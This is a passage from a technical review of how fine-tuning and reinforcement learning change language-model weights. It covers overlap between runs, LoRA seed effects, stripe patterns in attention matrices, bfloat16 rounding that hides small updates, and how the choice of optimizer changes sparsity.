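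$$\cos(\Delta W_1, \Delta W_2) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (\Delta W_1)_{ij}\,(\Delta W_2)_{ij}}{\lVert \Delta W_1 \rVert\,\lVert \Delta W_2 \rVert},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the root of the summed squares. Suppose two runs change the same million weights, all by the same amount, and agree on the sign for 60% of them. Their masks are identical, but the cosine is only $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$.

Two unrelated random updates to a 1,536 × 1,536 matrix typically have a cosine within about 0.001 of zero. A cosine of 0.03 is therefore far larger than chance would produce, but it is still very small in practice. The square of the cosine is the share of one update's squared size that lies along the other. This share is less than 0.1% at a cosine of 0.03 and 94% at a cosine of 0.97.

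A less strict measure asks whether two updates use the same main directions. Singular value decomposition writes an update as a sum of simple pieces,

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

ordered from the largest $\sigma_i$ to the smallest. Each piece measures how far the layer's input points along $v_i$ and adds a proportional amount of $u_i$ to the output. So $v_i$ is an input direction and $u_i$ an output direction. If $U_1$ and $U_2$ contain the top $k$ output directions of two updates, the overlap of the subspaces they span is

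$$\frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U_1^\top U_2 \rVert^2.$$

This overlap equals 1 if the subspaces coincide and averages $k/m$ for random $k$-dimensional subspaces of an $m$-dimensional output. Two updates can have an overlap of 1 and a cosine of 0, for example if they write to the same output directions in response to different inputs, as LoRA adapters nearly do.

### Full fine-tuning runs share some of their main directions

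*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* applies the subspace measure to full fine-tuning of two small open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M. The runs used instructions with example answers, Wikipedia text or Python code, and a further run used Wikipedia text with the words of each document shuffled. The figures are averages over all attention and MLP matrices, with $k = 16$.

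| Runs compared | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, two seeds | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Python, two seeds | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Instructions and Python | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia and Python | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia and shuffled Wikipedia | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Instructions and random subspaces | 0.04 | 0.02 |

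Runs on the same kind of data overlap most, but runs on quite different data still overlap four to six times as much as random subspaces. Rounding of stored weights can't explain this overlap, because these runs kept their weights in 32 bits and at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same. Because nearly every weight changed, comparing masks of changed weights would have been useless here.

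Changing the kind of data lowers the overlap by about a third in Qwen but by about three quarters in SmolLM2. The second seed in each pair also drew a different sample of examples, so two runs would probably agree more than these figures show if only the seed changed. The figures also cover only the 16 strongest directions. The strongest direction contained 4.2% of the squared size of the instruction update in Qwen and 8.3% in SmolLM2, and much of the rest was spread over many weaker directions outside those 16.

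Two runs can share main directions without having learned the same thing. A control experiment used DPO to train one Qwen model on real preferences and another on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of them, which left no net preference to learn. On about 190 held-out pairs, the model trained on real preferences favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the control 51%, about chance. Their updates still overlapped by 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between two seeds of ordinary DPO. Some overlap was expected because the prompts and answers were identical and half the labels still matched, but the result makes it hard to attribute the agreement between DPO runs to the preferences they learned.

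### Sharing a seed makes LoRA runs look more alike

LoRA runs trained on a single set of model answers agreed much more closely. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with several objectives on a stronger model's solutions to about 40,000 mathematics problems. They used rank-32 adapters on the attention matrices only and compared each objective's update with the one from plain SFT.

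| Method | Difference from plain SFT | Cosine with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | Trains only on correct answers | 0.977 |
| RIFT | Weights each answer by its reward | 0.967 |
| Offline GRPO | Scores fixed answers against their group's average | about 0.74 |
| DFT | Multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives it | 0.572 |
| DPO | Compares correct and incorrect answers in pairs | about 0.06 |
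| Online GRPO | Trains on answers the model writes during training | 0.025 |

Dropping the wrong answers (RFT) or weighting them by reward (RIFT) hardly changes the direction of the weight update compared with plain SFT. DPO moved the weights in an almost unrelated direction, but it also used a learning rate ten times smaller and about 1,800 pairs, compared with 75,000 examples for the other offline methods. In a separate test, changing only the learning rate by a factor of ten lowered the cosine between updates to about 0.55, so the learning rate could explain part of the difference in DPO's direction but probably not all of it.

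Every run in the table used seed 42 and the same random initial values for the adapters. When Nikolich and colleagues trained the same objective with seeds 42 and 123, the cosine of the two updates fell to 0.07–0.36, depending on the learning rate. Using a different seed therefore changed the update's direction much more than switching from SFT to RFT with the seed fixed, which gave a cosine of 0.996. The 0.97 figures show that the objectives are nearly interchangeable when everything else matches, but two independent runs should not be expected to agree that closely.

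The low agreement between seeds comes mostly from the random matrix $A$ in LoRA's update $BA$. The other matrix, $B$, starts at zero. Let $G$ be the gradient that full fine-tuning would use. One step of plain gradient descent sets $B$ to $-\eta\, G A^\top$, so the update is

$$BA = -\eta\, G A^\top A.$$

If $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, multiplying the gradient $G$ by $A^\top A$ roughly keeps the part of $G$ that lies along $r$ random input directions and discards the rest. A run with a different seed keeps a different random part of the same $G$, and the cosine between the two parts is about $r/n$. For a rank-16 adapter on a matrix with 1,536 inputs, this cosine is about 0.01, even though both runs had the same gradient.

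The output directions survive this process. If one direction dominates $G$, both random parts of $G$ still write mainly to that direction. Nikolich and colleagues compared the strongest direction of each update across the two seeds and found that the output directions agreed at 0.99 and the input directions at only 0.07. The cosine was highest at the largest learning rate, which makes sense if larger steps let $A$ move further from its random start.

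At a single seed, the main input directions of SFT, RFT, RIFT and offline GRPO agreed at 0.99 or more. Most of this agreement probably comes from starting with the same $A$, since it falls to 0.07 when only the seed changes. The single-seed result therefore may not support the inference by Nikolich and colleagues that these methods read from nearly the same inputs.

### Nearly orthogonal adapters can do the same job

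An adapter's output depends on a layer's input $x$ only through the $r$ numbers in $Ax$. Two random choices of $A$ produce different numbers, but if both sets keep enough of the information in $x$, each run can learn a $B$ that turns its own set into much the same output.

The most detailed evidence for this comes from *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, which compares 15 seeds of one training set-up, or 105 pairs. The adapters modify Qwen3-Omni, a model that takes text, audio and video, to predict brain scans of people watching films. Agreement between seeds is close to zero in the weights, but measured on real inputs it rises steadily through the model:

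| What the comparison covers | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|
| Weight updates | 0.026 |
| Change in one adapted module's output | 0.151 |
| Change in the model's internal features after 1 layer | 0.355 |
| After 16 layers | 0.595 |
| After 32 layers, where the predictions are made | 0.860 |
| Change in the predicted brain activity | 0.934 |

The updates were large, with top singular values 60% to 80% as large as those of the original matrices. The averaging out of random differences between layers does not by itself explain why agreement rises with depth. A model of that process predicts agreement of 0.82 to 0.87 by layer 8, but the measured value was 0.43 to 0.54. Perhaps the training objective constrains the final prediction much more than the computation in any one layer, so that computation is divided among the layers differently in runs with different seeds. The task is unusual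 for a language model, and the exact figures may not carry over to mathematics or instruction following.

Nikolich and colleagues have weaker evidence of the same kind for mathematics. When they averaged the updates from two seeds, the loss at the midpoint rose by only 0.004. The average would probably have performed much worse if the two runs had reached incompatible solutions. This shows that the solutions can be combined without harm, but not that they give the same answers.

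Mukherjee et al. and Zhu et al. measured mask overlap in full fine-tuning, which has no random $A$, so the choice of seed can't inflate or hide agreement in this way.

### Agreement between reinforcement learning updates

The online GRPO update had a cosine similarity of only 0.025 with the SFT update, although both runs used seed 42 and the same initial adapters. Offline GRPO, which scores answers in groups but takes them from the fixed dataset, had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with SFT. Training on the model's own answers seems to change the direction of the update much more than the GRPO objective does.

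Nikolich and colleagues also trained an adapter with online DAPO, and its cosine with the online GRPO adapter was −0.16. The two methods are closely related and were used for the same kind of task, so if the starting model largely determined the update, the cosine should have been clearly positive. The result is evidence against the idea that RLVR runs from one model all make roughly the same update. It is still compatible with the overlap that Zhu and colleagues found, since two runs can change the same weights in opposite directions. The comparison has only one run per method, and the adapters change only attention weights. Without a second seed of online GRPO, we can't tell whether two runs of that method would have a higher cosine.

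*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) reports a small positive similarity between two runs that trained Qwen3-14B to play chess. Both trained LoRA adapters with GRPO and a reward for legal, strong moves. One run trained for 500 steps and reasoned in written words. The other trained for 150 steps and did part of its reasoning in internal vectors that the model never turned into words. The cosine between the two runs' updates was +0.034. Across 280 matrices, it ranged from −0.205 to 0.240, averaging 0.052 in the first 27 layers and −0.011 in the last 13.

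Kshirsagar argues that unrelated updates of this rank would have cosines very close to zero, and concludes that the similarity is partly a general effect of the reward. Kshirsagar assumes that unrelated updates point in random directions, but both adapters started from the same SFT adapter and may have kept much of its $A$. A shared $A$ confines both updates to similar input directions, so individual matrices could have larger cosines by chance. The runs also share a base model and a chess task, so the similarity need not come from the reward. An update trained from the same checkpoint with a different reward would have been a better baseline.

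The chess runs are also not strictly independent, because they started GRPO from different weights. The written-reasoning run started from the SFT checkpoint, and the other started from that checkpoint after further training. *GRRR* (2026) provides some evidence that the starting point matters. It expresses each update in terms of the singular directions of the pretrained weights and compares the parts that mix those directions. SFT and reinforcement learning updates were substantially more aligned when trained separately from one base model than when reinforcement learning followed SFT. In the sequential case, the two updates were nearly orthogonal or pointed slightly against each other, possibly because SFT had already made the changes the two methods share.

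## Patterns in attention and MLP weights

Zhu and colleagues used the same five RLVR checkpoints to plot the consensus ratio of every coordinate in several matrices of block 13, to see where in a matrix the runs agree. The plots show light bands, where most runs changed the weights, between darker bands, where few did. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence of localized update routing, the claim that all training runs from a given base model make visible changes in the same regions of the weight matrices.

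### Stripes follow the channels of attention heads

The stripes run along rows in the query, key and value matrices and along columns in the output matrix. In both cases, each row or column corresponds to one channel of an attention head, meaning one entry of the head's vector. The other axis of each matrix corresponds to the residual stream.

This interpretation would be wrong if the plots showed transposed matrices. The query matrix is square, so its shape doesn't show its orientation, and Zhu and colleagues write the value matrix in transposed form in an appendix. However, in their plots of row and column change ratios, the dashed lines between heads divide the rows of the query matrix and the columns of the output matrix, so these two are not transposed. The key and value matrices should have the same orientation as the query matrix, because the model stores all three as the same kind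 of layer.

The change ratios vary within heads as well as between them. Each head in this model has 128 channels, some of which change much more than their neighbours, so differences between heads can't fully explain the stripes. The pattern is much weaker along the residual-stream axis. Averaging the query mask down its columns, or the output mask along its rows, shows no clear trend.

There is less evidence for the MLP. Zhu and colleagues plot only the down matrix. They count its bands as stripes but describe the direction of the stripes only for attention, so the bands could follow either neurons or residual-stream dimensions. If the MLP resembles attention, its stripes should follow neurons, along the columns of the down matrix and the rows of the gate and up matrices.

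The stripes are visible in images and curves, but no number is reported for their strength, so it is unclear how much of the above-chance overlap they account for.

### How the stripes develop during training

Zhu and colleagues also tracked the stripes in their own DAPO run, which started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. They measured the change ratios after 240, 720 and 1,200 gradient updates (steps 60, 180 and 300 of a 320-step run). The share of changed weights grew, but the peaks and troughs stayed in place, and the peaks matched the bands in the consensus maps of the five public checkpoints.

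Some of this stability is automatic. Most weights that have changed by update 240 will still differ from their base values at update 1,200, so the later profile contains much of the earlier one. A stricter test would be whether the weights that first changed after update 240 fall in the same rows. The match with the public checkpoints is better evidence because those are separate runs, although one of them probably used much of the same mathematics data.

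Stripes also appear in masks from models in two other families, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. These masks come from public checkpoints in which reinforcement learning started directly from the pretrained model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the bias is generic to RLVR, but each mask comes from a single run, so the masks don't show whether a second run on Llama or Mistral would put the stripes in the same places.

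### Differences between matrices

The changes are spread fairly evenly across weight matrices. Mukherjee and colleagues measured update sparsity for each layer and matrix after DPO and after PRIME and found similar values almost everywhere. The exception was layer normalization, whose weights hardly changed. Rounding alone could explain this. These weights are often close to 1, and neighbouring bfloat16 values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, which is thousands of times the size of a typical update.

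Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found modest but regular differences. They studied mid-training, an extra phase between pretraining and reinforcement learning, here on about 27 billion tokens of mostly mathematics, code, science and general web text. They applied GRPO to two 8-billion-parameter models, both with and without prior mid-training. Granite-3.3 is an ordinary transformer, while Nemotron-H combines attention with Mamba layers, which carry information along the text in a running state. The table gives the share of weights that reinforcement learning changed by more than 1% of their size.

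| Weights | Granite, after mid-training | Granite, from base | Nemotron-H, after mid-training | Nemotron-H, from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4.4% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| Key | 4.6% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 4.8% |
| Value | 5.7% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Output | 5.6% | 6.7% | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| Gate | 5.4% | 6.1% | – | – |
| Up | 4.9% | 5.5% | – | – |
| Down | 5.0% | 5.6% | – | – |
| Mamba input projection | – | – | 5.9% | 5.5% |
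| Mamba output projection | – | – | 6.5% | 5.9% |
| Mamba convolution | – | – | 17.4% | 17.7% |
| Mamba state parameters | – | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Normalization | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Value and output matrices changed most among the attention and MLP weights. Runwal and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly adjusts how the model reads from and writes to the residual stream. But query and key matrices, which also read from the residual stream, changed least in Granite. In Nemotron-H, the small convolution filters in the Mamba layers changed about twice as often as the value matrices.

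The order also differs in block 13 of the model that Zhu and colleagues studied, where the value matrix again changed most but the output matrix changed least. This finding makes a general rule about output matrices doubtful, but it doesn't refute the *PRISM* result, because the finding covers only one block of one model and the two studies count changes differently.

The 1% cutoff makes the updates look sparser than an exact comparison would, because a weight that moved by a single bfloat16 step counts as unchanged. Lowering the cutoff to 0.1% raises the share of Granite's weights counted as changed from 5.0% to 17.7%.

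Small weights also reach a relative cutoff more easily. The learning rate started at $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and fell linearly over 1,000 steps. Even a weight that moved in the same direction at every step would change by only about 0.00025, so weights larger than about 0.025 could hardly reach the cutoff. A matrix with many small weights would therefore rank high even if training moved every matrix equally. Comparing the sizes of the base weights in each matrix would show whether this explains the ranking.

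Mid-training had moved more than 90% of Granite's weights past the same cutoff, but it made little difference to the pattern. Granite's seven attention and MLP matrices rank in the same order whether training starts from the base model or the mid-trained one, apart from a tie between query and key. The share of value weights that changed was almost a third larger from the base model, so Runwal and colleagues overstate the match when they call the two footprints identical. They infer that the pattern is intrinsic to the optimization. The comparison covers only the share of weights changed in each matrix, so the two runs could have changed entirely different weights within each matrix and still produced the same table. The runs also started from different weights, so they are not independent in the sense used for mask overlap.

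The share of changed weights grew in these runs too, from about 1.5% at step 20 to between 5% and 6% by step 960. Mukherjee and colleagues saw the same trend in PRIME, where the unchanged share slowly fell and began to level off near 80%. So the final set of changed weights is not fixed at the start of training.

The total distance from the starting weights, by contrast, grew mostly in the first 200 to 400 steps and then levelled off, which Runwal and colleagues describe as front-loaded optimization. The learning rate schedule alone may explain this. Assuming the rate fell to zero, a run would cover 64% of its final distance by step 400 if every step pointed the same way, and about 89% if the steps pointed in random directions. The attention weights of Nemotron-H had covered 80% by then, which is between the two estimates.

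### The rank of the update

Reinforcement learning changed a minority of weights, but it did not confine the updates to a small subspace. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent directions, and LoRA keeps the rank of its updates low. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates from DPO, PRIME, KTO and GRPO checkpoints averaged between 99.2% and 99.8% of the highest possible rank.

Near-full rank is a weak finding, however, because even a large square matrix with random non-zero values in only 1% of its entries almost always has full rank. Rank also counts a direction the same whether it contains most of the update or almost none of it.

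Effective rank is more informative because it accounts for the size of each direction. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) reports average effective ranks of about 478 for the attention matrices and 1,522 for the MLP matrices in the update of a released medical model. The split of weights between attention and the MLP matches that of Qwen2.5-7B. If the model has the same shape, the highest possible ranks average 2,048 and 3,584, so the effective ranks are about 23% and 42% of the maximum. The MLP held 87.4% of these weights and 87.8% of the update's squared size, so attention and MLP weights moved by about the same amount on average.

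Updates from RLVR have a more uneven spectrum. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found one singular value that stands out, followed by a long, slowly declining tail that contains most of the update's squared size. The leading direction seems to matter far more for reasoning than its size suggests. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only that direction in each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the whole update, and reached about 99% of the trained model's reasoning performance. The same procedure failed for SFT and distillation, which needed more directions.

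Cai and colleagues describe this as recovering 99% of the gain, but their measure divides the model's accuracy by that of the fully trained model. If training raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, a model at 99% of the final accuracy would score 79.2%, which is 96% of the gain. Ye and colleagues note that the leading direction would be too weak to have much effect at its original size. The result shows that one amplified direction is enough for these benchmarks, but the full update may still be high-rank.

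### Change near the output of the model

The even spread of changes across layers seems to conflict with the common view that fine-tuning mostly affects late layers. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested that view in 240 runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each run, Billa fed the same 290 inputs to the model before and after training and compared its internal vectors at seven depths. The change in these vectors increased toward the output in 189 of the 190 runs that used standard training.

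These results concern representations, the vectors that a model computes, rather than weights. Each layer receives altered output from earlier layers, so its vectors can change even if its own weights do not. Differences can therefore build up with depth even when training changes all layers equally. Some training conditions also favoured the result. One froze the bottom half of the layers, and another varied the learning rate by layer, which normally gives early layers smaller steps.

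To separate the size of the weight updates from their effect, Billa rescaled the updates so that each layer's weights changed by the same relative amount at every step. In small models where the MLP follows attention, the increase toward the output remained in 10 of 12 tests. In small models that run attention and the MLP in parallel, it mostly disappeared, although it reappeared in a 1.4-billion-parameter model of that type. Larger updates in late layers thus explain part of the pattern in some models, but not all of it.

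None of the runs used instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, so they don't establish a depth pattern for the checkpoints in the mask studies. Reinforcement learning may change representations very little at any depth. Runwal and colleagues found that representation vectors from before and after reinforcement learning had a similarity above 0.998, on a scale from 0 to 1, at every layer of the three models they compared.

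### What could cause stripes

The form of the gradient offers one explanation. Ye and colleagues derive it for a layer that computes $h = Wx$. Let $\delta$ be the error signal at the layer's output, meaning the slope of the training objective with respect to $h$. A small change in $W_{ij}$ changes $h_i$ in proportion to $x_j$, so the gradient from one token is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\, x_j.$$

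The full gradient averages these products over many tokens, with weights that depend on the rewards. All of row $i$ receives large gradients if output channel $i$ usually has a large error signal, and all of column $j$ does if input channel $j$ is usually large. Differences in magnitude between channels therefore produce stripes without any rule that selects individual weights.

This explanation gives roughly the right orientation for the attention patterns. The error signal at a query channel is proportional to the matching key channel, because the two are multiplied in the attention score, so strong key channels would make the corresponding rows of the query matrix stand out. The input to the output matrix is a mixture of value vectors, so strong value channels would make the corresponding columns of that matrix stand out. The weak pattern along the other axis would follow if residual-stream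 dimensions differ less in strength than head channels do.

Adam removes much of this effect because a channel's strength contributes to the overall scale of the gradient, which largely cancels in Adam's steps. A channel whose gradients are a hundred times larger takes steps of the same size, unless the gradients are so small that the constant $\epsilon$ matters.

Under Adam, a weight moves further when its gradient keeps the same sign. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a weight whose gradient always has the same sign moves about 0.001 in 1,000 steps, whereas one whose gradient sign is random at each step typically ends up only about 0.00003 from where it started. Stripes could therefore mark channels whose error signals or inputs consistently have the same sign, rather than channels where these are simply large.

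Stripes could also appear if training moved all the weights equally far. The same update is more likely to change the stored bfloat16 value of a small weight than of a large one, so a row with small base weights would stand out. This explanation requires the typical size of the weights to vary more between head channels than between residual-stream dimensions, which anyone could check in the public base model.

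Existing experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Ye and colleagues use the gradient formula to explain why one direction dominates the update, not why stripes form. They also found that rank-1 LoRA updates matched the leading direction of full training better on the output side than on the input side. That would fit row stripes in the query matrix but not column stripes in the output matrix, whose columns correspond to inputs. LoRA's random starting matrix also weakens agreement on the input side, regardless of the gradient.

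Zhu and colleagues come closer with two tests. In the first, changed weights overlapped with small base weights more than expected by chance. This supports a role for weight size, but because the test counts individual weights, it doesn't show that the striped rows are the ones with small weights. In the second, they rotated or reordered the head channels of some layers without changing the model's function. In those layers, the overlap between the changed weights and those from an unaltered run fell to chance. But rotation mixes the channels of a head, which changes both the weight sizes and the gradients, so that result would be expected under either explanation. Comparing rows only on weights of equal size would be a more direct test.

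## How rounding decides which changes become visible

Small base weights could explain both the stripes and the overlap between runs, because rounding hides fewer changes to small weights. How much this effect can explain depends on how far training moves a weight compared with the gap to the next number that bfloat16 can store.

### How bfloat16 rounds a weight

A bfloat16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The exponent selects a range between two neighbouring powers of two, and the fraction selects one of 128 evenly spaced values in that range. The gap between neighbouring values is the unit in the last place, or ULP. For a weight $w$ with $2^e \le |w| < 2^{e+1}$,

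$$\text{ULP}(w) = 2^{e-7}.$$

All weights between 0.03125 and 0.0625 therefore have the same ULP, about 0.000244, and the ULP doubles at 0.0625. Training software normally converts 32-bit numbers to bfloat16 by rounding to the nearest value, so a weight that starts exactly on a bfloat16 value has to move more than half a ULP before its stored value changes. Half a ULP is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight, and most papers quote 1/256. Gao and Gao (2026) note in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* that the weights start exactly on bfloat16 values, so rounding hides small updates from the first step.

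Whether a hidden update is kept depends on whether the software stores a 32-bit master copy of the weights. Reinforcement learning frameworks usually do. The optimizer adds its updates to the master copy, which the software then rounds to produce the bfloat16 copy used to generate answers. An update too small to change the bfloat16 copy stays in the master copy, where later updates can add to it. Some set-ups save memory by keeping only the bfloat16 weights, so rounding permanently erases any update too small to change them.

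Keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights also affects which learning rate works best. In *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) trained only the last $k$ blocks of several models. They found that the best learning rate $\eta$ fell roughly as $1/k$ with a master copy, but as $1/\sqrt{k}$ when updates were applied directly to bfloat16 weights. Their explanation assumes that the best rate lowers the loss by a similar amount per step for every $k$. With a master copy, that amount is proportional to $k\eta$, so $\eta$ scales as $1/k$. Without one, they conjecture that the share of weights that change also grows in proportion to $\eta$, which would make the amount proportional to $k\eta^2$ and $\eta$ scale as $1/\sqrt{k}$.

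### A worked example

Suppose the learning rate is $10^{-6}$, every step moves a weight by exactly that much, and the software keeps a 32-bit master copy. A weight of 0.001 has a half-ULP of about 0.0000038, so its bfloat16 value changes after 4 steps in the same direction. A weight of 0.05 has a half-ULP of about 0.000122, so it needs about 122. If each step goes up or down at random, the average number of steps is roughly the square of these figures.

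| Base weight | Half a ULP | Steps needed, all in one direction | Steps needed, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00000024 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000038 | 4 | about 16 |
| 0.01 | 0.000031 | 31 | about 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.000122 | about 122 | about 15,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.00049 | about 488 | about 240,000 |

Real gradients probably fall between these two cases. Without a master copy, steps of this size would not change a weight larger than about 0.0005, however long the run lasted.

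### Why about 99% of weights keep their value in one step

Miahi and Belilovsky derive a limit on how far Adam can move a weight in one step. Adam's step is $\eta\,|m|/\sqrt{v}$, ignoring the tiny constant $\epsilon$. The running averages $m$ (of gradients) and $v$ (of their squares) give past gradients weights that shrink by factors $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ per step. With PyTorch's defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, the newest gradient gets a weight of 0.1 in $m$ and 0.001 in $v$, a ratio of 100. For older gradients the ratio is smaller, because $v$ forgets more slowly. So $v$ is at least a hundredth of the average of squared gradients that one would get using the weights in $m$. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, which gives $v \ge m^2/100$ and a step of at most $10\eta$. In general, after many steps,

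$$|\Delta w| \le \eta\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_2}}.$$

Many language-model recipes use $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which lowers the limit to about $1.41\eta$. With the defaults, steps rarely come close to the limit of $10\eta$. When Miahi and Belilovsky tested a sequence of 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by large constant ones, the step peaked at $6.57\eta$. A constant gradient gives a step of exactly $\eta$, and noise around a steady average tends to make the step smaller.

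If a weight starts exactly at a bfloat16 value, a step of size $s$ can change its bfloat16 value only if the weight's magnitude is less than roughly $256s$. At the learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ that Miahi and Belilovsky used, this limit is about 0.00077 for typical steps. In five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, between 94.8% and 97.6% of weights had magnitudes above that limit, and the median magnitude ranged from 0.0098 to 0.0177.

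In the worst case, a step of $10\eta$, the critical size is 0.0077, not far below the median weight magnitude of 0.0099 in Qwen2.5-7B. If the weights follow a bell curve, only about 60% of them would be certain to stay the same. The prediction that rounding hides 95% or more of updates therefore depends on steps being close to $\eta$, which Miahi and Belilovsky argue is likely but did not measure directly.

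They observed even fewer changes than they predicted, with about 99% of weights unchanged per step. They suggest this is because gradients often switch sign, which shrinks $m$, and because many master weights lie near the middle of their rounding interval. Gao and Gao found that 0.4% to 0.5% of the bfloat16 weights in Qwen3-1.7B changed per step at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. They calculated from the distribution of Adam's steps that 0.3% to 0.7% would change at that rate and 0.13% at $3 \times 10^{-7}$. The calculated share is roughly proportional to the learning rate, as Chen and colleagues conjecture.

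The number of weights that changed per step also followed the learning rate within a single run. Miahi and Belilovsky raised the rate from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps. Almost no weights changed at first, and the share that changed per step peaked at about 2% around step 20. The share then settled at 0.5% to 1% as Adam's running averages stabilized.

Even if each step changes few weights, a whole run can change many. If each step changed a new random 1% of weights, about 28% would have changed after 32 steps. Miahi and Belilovsky found that less than 3% had, so most steps must have changed the same weights again or changed some of them back. According to their appendix, however, these main results used pure bfloat16, which keeps no master copy, so large weights could hardly change at all.

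Two studies of Qwen3-1.7B suggest that something similar happens with a master copy. At the rate Gao and Gao measured, 270 steps would produce about 1.2 changes per weight on average. If these changes were distributed randomly, roughly 70% of weights would have changed at least once. But Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Adam?* that only 8.9% of weights had changed after GRPO training of about that length at the same learning rate. Their tolerance of $10^{-5}$ misses some changes to weights below 0.002, but too few to explain the difference. Visible changes seem to recur in a limited set of weights, as expected if small weights cross rounding boundaries often and large ones rarely do.

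### Did most weights receive no updates?

In the PRIME run studied by Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), 72% of the weights showed no change larger than $10^{-5}$ in bfloat16. The study describes these weights as never updated, but they could still have moved many times. If a weight's master value drifted from 0.05 to 0.0501, for example, the bfloat16 weight would look unchanged. Almost every weight had a non-zero gradient in Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs, and although PRIME is a different algorithm, it is hard to see why it would leave most weights with none.

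Zhu and colleagues tested the zero-gradient explanation by raising the learning rate. If the unchanged weights had no gradients, a higher rate would still leave them unchanged. Instead, they report that the sparsity largely disappeared, though they give no figures. A higher learning rate also changes the course of training, so the comparison is imperfect.

Changing the number format avoids that problem. Miahi and Belilovsky report that *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the sparsity disappears when the whole run uses 32-bit numbers. Zhu and colleagues, citing the same work, add that performance on the task did not improve. Reinforcement learning therefore does not need sparse visible changes to work.

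*Do We Need Adam?*, a later paper by the 2025 study's four authors and a fifth, moves toward this view. It says that gradients would be very unlikely to be sparse with unlimited precision, and attributes the sparsity to many updates being close to zero and to rounding suppressing them. The dispute over whether most weights stay exactly the same is close to settled, but neither the learning-rate test nor the 32-bit test shows whether weights in some places move further than in others. Almost every weight changes in both tests, so answering that question would take top-k masks from independent runs.

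### Hidden changes can affect behaviour

Changes too small to alter a bfloat16 weight can still affect a model's performance. Gao and Gao trained a model on 64 logic puzzles at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. In one optimizer step, a 32-bit copy went from solving 17% of the puzzles to solving 84%, while a bfloat16 copy was still at 19% after three steps.

A single step can have such a large effect because many tiny changes to the weights add up. After Adam's standard correction for starting its averages at zero, $m/\sqrt{v}$ is +1 or −1 for almost every weight on the first step. Nearly all 1.7 billion weights therefore move by the full learning rate, each in the direction that raises the reward.

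The model that generates the answers consequently lags behind the master copy, by an estimated 50 to 150 steps according to Gao and Gao. They propose replacing ordinary rounding with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. A master weight 30% of the way from one bfloat16 value to the next rounds up 30% of the time, so the average rounded value equals the master value. Stochastic rounding, combined with computing the training loss on the same rounded copy, was more accurate than ordinary rounding by over one point in 18 of 25 matched pairs of runs, and less accurate by over one point in one pair. The average gain was 6.1 points.

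The part of the update hidden by rounding does not always help. With ordinary rounding, the 32-bit master copy sometimes scored 12 to 50 points below the bfloat16 copy made from it. Only the bfloat16 copy generates answers during training, so training does not test whether the master copy works. A change mask made from bfloat16 files describes the model that people use, but it can miss much of what the optimizer did.

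### What happens without Adam

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight by the learning rate times its gradient. Unlike Adam, it doesn't divide by the typical size of past gradients, so weights with small gradients take small steps. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two in GRPO training, along with RMSProp, which keeps Adam's division but doesn't average gradients, and SGD with momentum, which averages gradients but doesn't divide. AdamW is Adam with a separate term that shrinks the weights slightly. The table gives the share of weights that changed by more than $10^{-5}$ in training on mathematics, and the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks with answers of up to 8,000 tokens.

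| Optimizer | Qwen3-8B, changed | Qwen3-1.7B, changed | Qwen3-8B, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 8.70% | 8.91% | 69.5 |
| RMSProp | 13.53% | 13.57% | 71.1 |
| SGD | 0.01% | 0.06% | 70.0 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.01% | 0.06% | 67.3 |

The two optimizers that divide updates by past gradient size changed hundreds of times as many weights as the two that don't. Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that this division enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise suppress. In a 500-step run on tasks that grow harder as the model improves, AdamW also changed far more weights than SGD (13.3% versus 0.16%).

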